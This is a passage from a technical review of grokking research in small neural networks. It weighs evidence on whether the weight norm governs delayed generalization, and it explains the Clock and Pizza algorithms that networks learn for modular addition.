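so that larger weights lowered the loss. The coefficient δ was only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but AdamW rescales small gradients, so even a weak push can matter once the network has fitted its training set. The norm kept growing from a starting point far above *Omnigrok*'s Goldilocks zone, and test accuracy still rose late.

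This is a direct counterexample on MNIST, but it is narrower than later papers suggest. Training used a weight decay of 0.01 throughout, so the result doesn't show grokking without weight decay. In Golechha's run on IMDb film reviews, which used the original loss, the norm fell. The MNIST result is also subject to Chou and colleagues' doubt about whether the delay on MNIST is the same phenomenon as the delay in arithmetic.

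Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report rising norms in modular arithmetic without weight decay, and conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential to grokking. However, they trained each network by distillation, in which a "student" network learns partly by matching the output probabilities of a "teacher" network. The teacher had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus, and students generalized from as little as 20% of the table. Without a teacher, a network trained on 30% of the table grokked within 15,000 iterations with weight decay but not without it. The experiment shows that a network that generalizes can have a larger norm than it started with, but it is weak evidence that a network can learn the rule with neither a teacher nor weight decay.

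The best counterexample in modular addition comes from Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. They replaced weight decay with penalties on other properties of the weights. Penalizing the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, favours sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. Penalizing the nuclear norm, the sum of a weight matrix's singular values, favours low-rank matrices, which are built from only a few independent patterns.

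Notsawo and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, and it grokked with either penalty. Under the ℓ₁ penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased even though the network generalized.

They also proved a general version of the timing rule. Let α be the learning rate and β the strength of the penalty. If β is small and the loss meets a condition near the starting weights, the network fits its training set first and then needs on the order of

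1/(αβ)

further steps to bring the penalized quantity close to its minimum. The network groks if that minimum corresponds to a solution that generalizes. *Omnigrok*'s inverse dependence on learning rate and weight decay therefore doesn't single out the weight norm. Any weak pressure towards a general solution should produce the same pattern.

#### A rounding error that stops training

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Lucas Prieto and colleagues proposed that networks trained without weight decay may sometimes fail to grok because of floating-point errors. Singh and colleagues adopt their view that weight decay mainly limits these errors.

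The problem lies in softmax, which turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. After a network has fitted its training set, cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the logits apart.

In 32-bit floating point, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 leaves it at 1. With 113 candidate answers, the wrong ones drop out of the softmax sum when the correct logit leads them all by about 21. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the gradient stops increasing the correct logit. In exact arithmetic the loss would still be positive, and training would continue. Weight decay can prevent the stall by keeping the logits small.

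Prieto and colleagues' remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential of a logit x with 1 + x when x is positive and 1/(1 − x) when it is negative, so the scores grow much more slowly. Singh and colleagues used StableMax, but their network without weight decay or a teacher didn't grok in 15,000 iterations. So rounding was probably not the only obstacle in their experiment, although a longer run might have succeeded.

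### Whether networks grok at one particular norm

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, recorded the norm at which six networks grokked addition modulo 97. They used the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is the weight norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. Five of the networks had a width of 512. Some used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU:

| Network | Weight decay | Delay in steps | RMS norm at grokking |
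|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer, GELU | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 |
| Multilayer, GELU | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 |
| Multilayer, ReLU | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer | 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer | 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 |

The average is 0.0219 ± 0.0032. Manir and Rupa infer that networks of a given width share a threshold, and that the other settings determine how quickly the norm reaches it.

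The three multilayer networks grokked at nearly the same norm, despite very different delays. But raising the transformer's weight decay from 1 to 5 lowered its norm at grokking by more than a third, which a fixed threshold would not predict. Each row is a single run with one random seed. The sixth network, half as wide, grokked at a norm of 0.0695.

The agreement also depends on using the RMS norm, whereas *Omnigrok*'s account concerns the total norm. The transformers have nearly three times as many weights as the multilayer networks, so at the same RMS norm their total norm is about 1.7 times as large.

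Truong and colleagues made similar measurements in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, using 12 to 16 seeds per setting. Their main network had two layers of weights after the embeddings and learned addition modulo 59. At a weight decay of 1, the average norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of data used for training rose from 30% to 65%. At a weight decay of 3, varying the learning rate tenfold changed the norm at grokking by less than 1% but changed the time to grok sevenfold.

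Weight decay did change the norm at which networks grokked, from about 49 at a decay of 3 to 55 at a decay of 1 and 63 at a decay of 0.3. So networks with the same design and the same weight decay tend to grok at nearly the same norm. This could mean that a network must reach that norm before it can generalize, or only that weight decay has usually brought the weights to that size by the time it does. To tell which, an experimenter has to hold the norm at a different value.

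### Whether the norm sets the timing

Truong and colleagues did this in June 2026. They trained networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 59 until the networks had memorized it. From then on, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step to keep the norm at ρ times 54.6, its usual value at grokking. Networks held at different norms had the same starting weights and the same training examples. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy over 16 seeds, for the lowest and highest of four learning rates:

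| ρ | Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every norm in the table, so none of these values is a gate. They took much longer at larger norms. Truong and colleagues fit the time with

T ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

This predicts an increase by a factor of e^(7.5 × 0.30) ≈ 9.5 from ρ = 0.85 to ρ = 1.15. The measured factor is 9.0 at the lower learning rate.

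A high norm therefore delayed generalization but did not prevent it. At a learning rate of 0.001 and ρ = 1.30, half the networks needed about 28,000 steps or more to generalize, so if training had stopped at 20,000 steps, those networks would have seemed to fail.

The result supports a causal role for the norm but contradicts *Omnigrok*'s explanation of the delay. The norm stayed constant during the delay before these networks generalized, so the delay cannot have been the time the norm took to fall.

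The clamp also cancels weight decay almost exactly, because weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor and the clamp scales them back up. The remaining constraint is the fixed weight norm. This would fit Varma and colleagues' account, in which a limited norm favours the more efficient circuit, but Truong and colleagues didn't intervene on the circuits.

#### How far the exponential law holds

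A finer sweep at a learning rate of 0.001 supports the exponential up to ρ = 1.25. Above that, the delay grows more slowly than the formula predicts. Separate fits for the moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71 gave exponents of 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07. Truong and colleagues show that one shared exponent of about 7.5 fits all four well, but the fitted exponents fall steadily as the modulus grows, so it is unclear whether the shared exponent would hold for much larger tables. Too low a norm can also prevent grokking within the allotted steps, as it did for networks held at ρ = 0.85 with modulus 31.

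At high learning rates, the fit is worse than Truong and colleagues suggest. With a learning rate of 0.008, the time roughly doubles from ρ = 0.85 to 1.00 and then grows more than sixfold from 1.00 to 1.15. An exponential would give the same factor for both steps. Larger norms mean longer waits at all four learning rates, but the exponential form does not hold at all of them.

It is unclear whether the clamp shows anything beyond the effect of weaker or stronger weight decay. Truong and colleagues concede that the faster grokking below the usual norm is indistinguishable from the effect of stronger decay. They argue that the slow grokking above the usual norm is different because no strength of weight decay lets a network settle at norms of 63 to 71.

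But their comparison covered weight decays from 1 to 8, and in their earlier measurements, networks trained with a decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63. The clamp holds networks at the same norm when ρ = 1.15. Comparing the delays of these two groups would show how much of the slowdown is due to the norm itself.

Two other controls are more convincing. Clamping at ρ = 1.00 caused essentially no delay, so the repeated rescaling itself does not slow the network. Rescaling the weights once and then releasing them changed the time to grok by at most about 15% because the norm soon returned to its usual course, so the norm has to stay high to cause a long delay.

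#### Attention and LayerNorm

Raising ρ also delayed grokking in a one-layer attention model, but the exponent was 15.45, about twice as large. Networks held at ρ = 0.85 grokked after a median of 718 steps, while those held at ρ = 1.15 took 73,966, about 103 times as many.

That model had no LayerNorm, a standard transformer component that rescales a network's activations to a fixed spread. Doubling the weights just before a LayerNorm has almost no effect on what comes after it, so the total weight norm is a poor indicator of the size of the outputs.

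When Truong and colleagues added LayerNorm, the total weight norm at grokking varied widely between settings. Only the norm of the final layer, which comes after the last LayerNorm and sets the size of the logits, stayed nearly constant. Holding this norm high delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two, and clamping an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

They also tried sparse parity, in which the answer depends on a few of many binary inputs. On this task, networks with clamped norms behaved like unclamped networks with a different weight decay, so the clamp gave no evidence of an effect separate from weight decay.

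The paper is a preprint by an independent group of four people in Hanoi, who work at a small company, a bank and a banking academy. They released their code and the results for every seed, so others can easily try to replicate the work. The exponents should count as provisional unless other groups obtain them too. The broader finding has some independent support, since *Omnigrok*'s single run at a low fixed norm also generalized early.

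#### Comparison with the logarithmic law

In March 2026, the group had published a law for networks whose norm is free to fall. Let V_mem be the squared norm at memorization and V_post the squared norm after grokking. Truong and colleagues' norm-separation law is

T_grok − T_mem = Θ[ln(V_mem/V_post)/γ_eff]

where γ_eff is the rate at which the optimizer shrinks the weights, and Θ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors. This is nearly *Omnigrok*'s formula, ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ). Squaring the norms only doubles the logarithm, and Θ absorbs the 2.

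The additions are a proof of lower and upper bounds on the delay, and a larger test. Across 293 runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to weight decay and to the learning rate, and its correlation with the logarithm of the norm ratio was 0.91. Predictions made when the network had just memorized its training set were off by 35% on average.

The proof assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near the solutions that fit the training set. The paper's condition for this requires a width far above 2,000, but the experiments used a width of 128. Truong and colleagues argue that the condition is stricter than necessary, because the measured norm declined at a rate very close to exponential.

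The logarithmic and exponential laws describe different experiments, and a worked example shows how different. Suppose one network starts its decline from a norm 1.15/0.85, or 1.35, times as large as another's. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, *Omnigrok*'s formula adds

ln(1.35)/(0.001 × 1) ≈ 300 steps

to the delay. Holding a network at a norm larger by the same factor added about 12,000 steps in the clamp experiment.

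The two laws are compatible if generalization is slow at high norms and much faster at low ones. A network whose norm is free to change passes through the high norms fairly quickly, so it would make most of its progress when the norm is near its lowest. The norm at grokking would then look like a threshold, even though the network could have generalized at a higher norm with enough time.

### Whether the norm stands in for something else

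Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo compared networks with equal norms in a 2023 paper on "lottery tickets", sparse subnetworks that train well by themselves. As Truong and colleagues describe the result, a sparse subnetwork generalized faster than a dense network with the same norm, so a network's structure affects the delay independently of its norm. This is consistent with the clamp experiment, which compared networks of the same structure at different norms.

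*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) also connects grokking with sparsity, on a task from a physicists' model of magnetism. The network became sparser as it grokked. With ordinary starting weights and no weight decay, its sparsity didn't change and it didn't grok. Since the starting weights and the weight decay changed together, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

The norm can also fall without producing generalization. Notsawo and colleagues show this with a task that needs no neural network. The task is to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums of those numbers. Many lists give the same 30 sums. Gradient descent with an ℓ₁ penalty soon finds a wrong list that fits the sums, and much later finds the correct, sparse list.

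With weight decay and large starting values, the norm falls and the error changes abruptly, but training never finds the correct list. Weight decay pushes training towards the list with the smallest norm, which spreads its values over many entries. Notsawo and colleagues prove that weight decay can't recover the correct list here, except in special cases. Lowering the norm helps only if the solutions that generalize have small norms.

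#### The linear mapping number

The linear mapping number, from *Grokking as Compression* (October 2023), is the MIT group's own alternative to the norm. To calculate it, Liu and colleagues record each output at 21 evenly spaced points on the line between two inputs, i and j. They then compute r², the square of the correlation between the output and the distance travelled, and average it over all the outputs:

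L_ij = average r² along the line from i to j

L_ij equals 1 if the outputs change along straight lines, and 0 if they trace symmetric parabolas. The values for all pairs of N inputs form an N × N matrix. Let q_k be the absolute values of its eigenvalues, divided by their total so that they add up to 1. Then

S = −Σ q_k log₂ q_k

linear mapping number = 2^S

This is the same calculation used for the effective dimension of the embeddings, applied to a different matrix. If the inputs fall into c equal groups, and the outputs are perfectly linear within each group but not at all linear between groups, the linear mapping number is c.

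This number followed test loss more simply than the norm did, and it also revealed a change that the norm did not show. On a task that combines two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit, it rose from about 15 to about 20 after the network had generalized, then fell again.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched from three cases per digit to four and back. A network needs only three cases per digit if it treats (0,1) and (1,0) alike, and four if it doesn't, which gives 15 or 20 cases across five digits. Liu and colleagues left a direct check of the weights for later work.

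Liu and colleagues didn't test whether holding the linear mapping number fixed or changing it would affect the delay. The number also depends on the layer from which it is measured. Measured from the first hidden layer, it fell as the network moved towards generalization, but measured from the embeddings or the second hidden layer, it levelled off soon after memorization. A low number doesn't guarantee generalization, because an untrained network is also close to linear.

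Golechha proposed three other measures: how many neurons are nearly inactive, how concentrated the weights are, and how much the outputs change when a random 10% of a layer's weights are set to zero. These tracked generalization on MNIST even when the weight norm rose. Like the linear mapping number, they have so far been shown only to correlate with generalization.

#### An intervention that leaves the norm alone

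In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, the Hanoi group (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also tested a different candidate, spectral entropy. It measures how evenly a transformer's internal representation spreads over its available directions, from 0 for a single direction to 1 for an even spread. In all ten seeds, spectral entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network generalized, an average of 1,020 steps earlier.

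They then mixed the network's internal representations during training to stop the entropy from falling, which delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of an undisturbed network, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps. They conclude that the fall in entropy, rather than the norm, mainly drives generalization.

This result and the group's later claim that the norm sets the timescale can both be right, although they look inconsistent. Because the experiment matched the norms, it shows that something else can cause a delay, but not that the norm has no effect. Mixing the representations might also slow learning in ways unrelated to entropy. In some multilayer networks, entropy fell but the networks never grokked, so a fall in entropy isn't enough to cause grokking.

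### Which claims survive

| Claim | Verdict | Where it holds or fails |
|---|---|---|
| The norm must fall | False in general | Norms usually fall under weight decay, but networks have grokked with rising norms under an ℓ₁ penalty and with constant norms under a clamp |
| Networks grok at one particular norm | False as a requirement | The norm at grokking is nearly constant for one network design, task size and weight decay, but networks held at other norms also grok |
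| The norm sets the timing | Supported, mainly by one group | Modular addition in small networks without LayerNorm; weak with LayerNorm, and not separable from weight decay on sparse parity |
| The norm only accompanies another change | Too strong | Other properties clearly matter, but changing the norm alone changed the delay |

The evidence supports a narrower version of the norm account than *Omnigrok*'s. In small networks whose weights directly set the size of their outputs, a persistently large norm slows the change from memorizing sums to computing them. The norm does not indicate what computation the network is gradually learning.

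## The Clock algorithm, and how training builds it

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what the weights compute in a one-layer transformer that grokked addition modulo 113 after training on 30% of the addition table. The network had 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads (copies of the attention component that run in parallel) and 512 ReLU neurons. It fitted its training set early and generalized after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through that set. The researchers concluded that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles. They called this method "Fourier multiplication", and Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock.

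### Adding angles

On a clock face, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°. Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 60°, which is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12).

A network has no built-in step for adding angles. Its embeddings store the cosine and sine of each number's angle, and it needs the cosine and sine of the total. Two school identities give them:

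cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 8 + 6, x is 240° and y is 180°:

cos 420° = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5

sin 420° = (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866

These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores each candidate answer c by how close its angle is to the total:

cos(60° − 30°c) = 0.5 cos(30°c) + 0.866 sin(30°c)

The score is 1 for c = 2, about 0.87 for c = 1 and c = 3, and −1 for c = 8, which is on the opposite side of the clock. This step is easy for a network because cos(30°c) and sin(30°c) don't depend on the inputs, so they can be fixed weights. The hard part is multiplying the cosines and sines of the two inputs.

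The trained network does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/p, so the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle k times. The logit for c adds up the scores from all the circles:

logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

### Why the network uses several frequencies

In principle one circle is enough, since the cosine is highest at the right answer, but the margin is tiny. At frequency 14, adding 8 to a number moves it 8 × 14 = 112 steps round a circle of 113 steps, one short of a full turn. Numbers that differ by 8 are therefore neighbours, and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one. Because 113 is prime, every frequency uses the same equally spaced points in a different order, so the margin is always 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015.

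A second circle helps because it has different neighbours. At frequency 35, numbers that differ by 8 are almost opposite each other, and the wrong answer scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal coefficients, the margins are:

| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Best score of a wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
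| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.466 | 0.53 |
| All five | 5 | 2.590 | 2.41 |

If the network put the same total coefficient of 5 on a single frequency, its margin would be less than 0.008, about 300 times smaller than with all five. To be equally confident in its answers, it would need much larger logits and therefore larger weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which is probably one reason trained networks use several frequencies.

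### Evidence from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to look for circles in the embeddings. Random embeddings would spread over all 56 possible frequencies. The trained embeddings concentrated on six, and later parts of the network used five of them. The attention heads and neurons also responded in regular waves as the inputs changed.

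They next tested the formula for the logits. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 input pairs, about 1.4 million in total. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95% of their variance. When they replaced the network's logits with the formula's values, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% seems to be mostly noise.

The strongest evidence comes from ablation, deleting part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. The neurons affect the logits through ten main directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Deleting these directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

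It is less clear that the network multiplies as the identities suggest. Only two of its attention heads multiply the inputs together, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two mainly make the embeddings larger. The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come mostly from the ReLU neurons, which have no exact multiplication step. Most of these neurons behave like products. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance. Still, the logits are clearer evidence of what the network computes than of how it does so, which left open the possibility of a different method, such as the Pizza algorithm.

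Four more runs with different random seeds each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Nanda and colleagues conclude that all their networks that were trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the same algorithm. The evidence is weakest for a network trained on 80% of the table, which used only two frequencies. The cosine formula explained just 64% of the variance in its logits, although its test accuracy was above 99.95%.

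### Three phases of training

Once they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in earlier versions of it. They defined two measures of progress:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the logits. It falls as the Clock becomes able to answer without help.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training set when the key frequencies are missing from the logits. It rises as the network comes to depend on the Clock for answers it had memorized.

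These measures divide the training run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the test loss barely changes for 8,000 epochs while the Clock grows steadily. The memorized part of the network still adds errors to the logits for held-out pairs, which hides the improvement. The test loss drops suddenly when the memorized part shrinks during cleanup.

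The two measures have limited use for prediction. They depend on the key frequencies, which researchers know only after training. Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, but this still works only for modular addition. The measures also can't be used to predict when generalization will happen. Memorization ended at around 1,400 epochs for all five seeds, but the later phases varied in length.

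The sum of the squared weights fell slowly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, so the researchers attribute both phases to weight decay. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. In a run with no weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the Clock did not form. Moderate dropout worked in place of weight decay, but an ℓ₁ penalty did not. Notsawo and colleagues later got a different network to grok with an ℓ₁ penalty, so the earlier failure probably depended on the settings.

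Weaker weight decay made grokking slower, as the loss curves show. (The appendix text gives about 3,000 epochs at a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3, which contradicts its own statement that weaker decay is slower. The two numbers may have been swapped.)

For addition modulo 53, the network never generalized at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a small table is easy to memorize, so stronger weight decay is needed to favour the general solution. This is hard to reconcile with the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues, in which the strength of weight decay does not determine which solution the network learns. On their theory, the networks with weaker decay might have generalized with more training.

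### Which circles survive

Each seed ends with a different set of frequencies, so something in the random initialisation must favour some frequencies over others. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an MIT study co-authored by Liu and Tegmark, looked for that advantage. Its network learned addition modulo 59 from 80% of the addition table. The network concatenated the two 128-dimensional embeddings instead of adding them, then passed them through two layers of 100 neurons.

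The strength of each circle in the embeddings comes from a Fourier sum:

F_k = Σ E_n e^(−2πikn/p)

signal of frequency k = |F_k|²

Frequencies k and p − k describe the same circle, so there are 29 circles for p = 59. Random embeddings contain all of them at roughly similar strength. During training, most shrink almost to nothing, and three to five usually remain.

For each of ten sets of starting embeddings, Ding and colleagues repeated the training 50 times with new data splits and new random values for the other weights. Circles with a stronger initial signal survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the signal of one circle directly. The circle almost always survived when they made its signal much stronger than average, and rarely when they made it much weaker.

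Kitouni found a circle in untrained embeddings but could pick it out only in hindsight, which raised doubt about it. This experiment partly answers that doubt, because when the researchers changed a circle's starting strength, the outcome also changed.

The early change in a circle's signal also mattered. Weight decay shrinks almost all the signals at first, but those that shrink more slowly are more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used both the initial signal and its early change predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. But if only three to five of the 29 circles survive, always predicting that a circle dies is right 83 to 90% of the time, so the score means little unless the researchers balanced the numbers of surviving and dying circles.

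#### An ecological model

Ding and colleagues compare the circles to species that live on limited resources. They first tried the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey and which include products of two populations. These fitted the data closely, but there were so many free coefficients that errors built up when the researchers used them to predict a whole training run. A linear model worked better:

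dx/dt = Ax + b

Here x is the list of signals, and each entry of the matrix A measures the effect of one circle's signal on the growth of another's. A negative entry means competition and a positive one means cooperation. The fit remained good when they forced most entries of A to be zero.

For 29 circles, A and b have 870 coefficients, which the researchers fit separately to the first 1,000 steps of each run. A good fit therefore shows that a simple equation can describe a run afterwards, but not that anyone could write down A before training and predict which circles will survive.

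Other experiments give the resource analogy some support. Networks with larger embeddings kept more circles, and those trained with stronger weight decay kept fewer. With no weight decay, all the circles survived and the network failed to generalize.

The circles also depend on each other. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle of a trained network, it could not do the task. The loss was still high with two circles and close to zero with three. They then tried to train a single-circle network by deleting all the other circles from its starting embeddings, but some of them returned during training and the network ended with four. Training with only two circles worked when they were the strongest two from an earlier run, but not when they were chosen at random.

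They find this puzzling, because a Clock needs only one circle. One possible explanation is that a single circle has a small margin, about 0.006 for p = 59, so a network would need very large logits to reach a low loss. Another is that these networks do not use the Clock.

### How one frequency takes over a neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived equations for the early growth of each frequency. They studied a network with no separate embeddings and a single layer of 512 neurons, trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron has one input weight for every number and one output weight for every answer. By the end of training, both sets of weights follow cosine waves with the same frequency k:

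input weight for j = α cos(2πkj/p + φ)

output weight for j = β cos(2πkj/p + ψ)

The shifts satisfy ψ = 2φ. This makes sense because both inputs pass through the same wave, and each picks up a shift of φ. The part of the neuron's response that depends on a + b therefore has a shift of 2φ, and the output wave must have the same shift to peak at the right answer.

At the start, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of all 11 frequencies. Each has its own amplitudes α and β, and its own misalignment D = 2φ − ψ. For very small starting weights, and neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU, He and colleagues derive

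dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

A well-aligned frequency has cos D close to 1, so it grows quickly, and larger amplitudes generally speed up the alignment, which widens small leads. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, with α = √2 β, and one starts 10% stronger. The equations give β(t) = β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t) for each. When the stronger frequency has grown a hundredfold, it is 11 times as strong as the other, if the weights are still small enough for the equations to hold.

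He et al. call this a lottery, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting amplitudes and misalignment. No frequency appears in another's equations, so at this stage each grows at its own rate without affecting the others, unlike the interacting frequencies in Ding et al.'s model.

Their proof of the lottery covers only the case where all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal amplitudes. It shows that the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate. They studied unequal amplitudes only in simulations. The proof also assumes training on the full table, where grokking can't occur because no examples are held out for testing. With ReLU neurons, the pattern is slightly less clean because small amounts of other frequencies are also present.

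#### Pruning the other frequencies

To produce grokking, He and colleagues trained the network on 75% of the table with a weight decay of 2. By about step 2,200 it had memorized the training set. One frequency already stood out in each neuron, but traces of the others remained. Test accuracy was around 70%, because the network adds its inputs and so treats a + b and b + a alike. It failed on every held-out pair whose mirror image was also missing from the training set. A random split leaves only about 37 such pairs among the 132 held out, so the delayed rise in test accuracy comes from a small number of examples.

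The test loss then dropped sharply as the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing and the others faded. He and colleagues attribute the fading to weight decay. After about step 10,000 the training loss was too small to have much effect, and weight decay slowly removed what was left.

The weight norm was still rising while test loss dropped sharply, and fell only in the last stage. Weight decay can therefore help remove unwanted frequencies even while the total norm grows. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, the norm fell throughout circuit formation and cleanup.

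The networks also differ in how many frequencies they keep. In He and colleagues' network, each neuron keeps one frequency, but together the neurons keep all 11. Nanda and colleagues' transformer keeps five of 56, and Ding and colleagues' networks keep three to five of 29.

Keeping more frequencies lowers the loss. When He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 neurons and fixed amplitudes, the average loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to about 0.03 with four and almost zero with all 11. One plausible reason other networks keep fewer is that each circle takes up space in a shared embedding, which weight decay penalizes. He and colleagues' trained network has no shared embedding and has about 47 neurons for every frequency. None of these studies tested this explanation by changing only the embedding layer.

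### What this adds to the circle of 2022

In 2022, Liu and colleagues saw a circle appear in the first two principal components of a transformer's embeddings when the network generalized. Later work changes this account in three ways.

The embeddings usually contain several circles. Principal component analysis ignores frequency, so it can mix circles of similar strength in one plot. Ding and colleagues compared the principal components with the Fourier circles in the same embeddings and found that they matched only loosely.

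The structure also starts to form before a plot is likely to show it. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the restricted loss began to fall thousands of epochs before the test loss did, but the embeddings became concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during cleanup. A circle that seems to appear when the network generalizes may have been growing for a long time, hidden by what was left of the other frequencies.

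The growth equations of He and colleagues give a reason for the circles to form, which the effective theory of 2022 lacked. The equations apply directly to modular addition, where any wave whose input and output shifts match will grow. They explain why a neuron settles on one frequency, but a circle in the embeddings is not enough to determine how the rest of the network combines two points on it.

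## The Pizza algorithm, and the case that networks learn different algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained two networks that place numbers on circles in the same way but combine them differently. Both were one-layer transformers with 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and both learned addition modulo 59 from 80% of the table. Model B had ordinary attention, which let it multiply its inputs, and it used the Clock. In Model A, the researchers fixed the attention so that it always passed both numbers on at full strength. Model A therefore had to work mainly with the sum of the two embeddings, and it used the Pizza. (The sentence that opens Section 4 of their paper swaps the two models by mistake.)

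Several earlier studies suggested that networks trained on well-understood tasks rediscover familiar algorithms. Zhong and colleagues present Model A as a counterexample. It answers every sum correctly, but by a method few people would think of.

### Finding the slice

The Pizza uses the midpoint of the two embeddings, which usually lies inside the circle. With each number a at the angle wa, as in the Clock (w = 2πk/p), the midpoint of a and b is

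cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in brackets is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The absolute value of the factor in front, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. If the factor is negative, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction.

On a clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is at 210° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, the same total as the Clock algorithm, which is equivalent to 60°, or two o'clock.

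The doubling is necessary because midpoints with the same answer can lie in two opposite directions from the centre, and doubling the angle makes those directions match. For example, 1 + 1 and 8 + 6 both equal 2 on the clock, but their midpoints are at 30° and 210°. The midpoints for each answer lie along a line through the centre. With 12 hours there are 12 such lines, which divide the pizza into 24 slices, two for each answer.

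A layer of ReLU neurons can double an angle approximately, because it can compute absolute values: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The useful fact is that

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at 0°, 45° and 90°, and never differ by more than about 0.17. If the midpoint is (x, y), a network can therefore compute

u = |x| − |y|

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

as approximate coordinates of a point at double the angle. For 8 + 6, u is 0.32 and v is 0.61. That point is at about 63°, and the nearest hour is still 2.

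The network scores each answer c by how well its direction matches (u, v), which gives

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock's logit is the second factor alone. The Pizza's extra factor comes from adding the embeddings. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric combination of the two inputs' sines and cosines that doesn't multiply them together contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). They therefore identify the Pizza by this pattern in the logits rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons.

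### The problem with opposite numbers

The Pizza algorithm fails on 8 + 2. The two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The centre has no direction, so every answer gets a score of zero. The same happens with 9 + 3 and 7 + 1, although all three sums have different answers.

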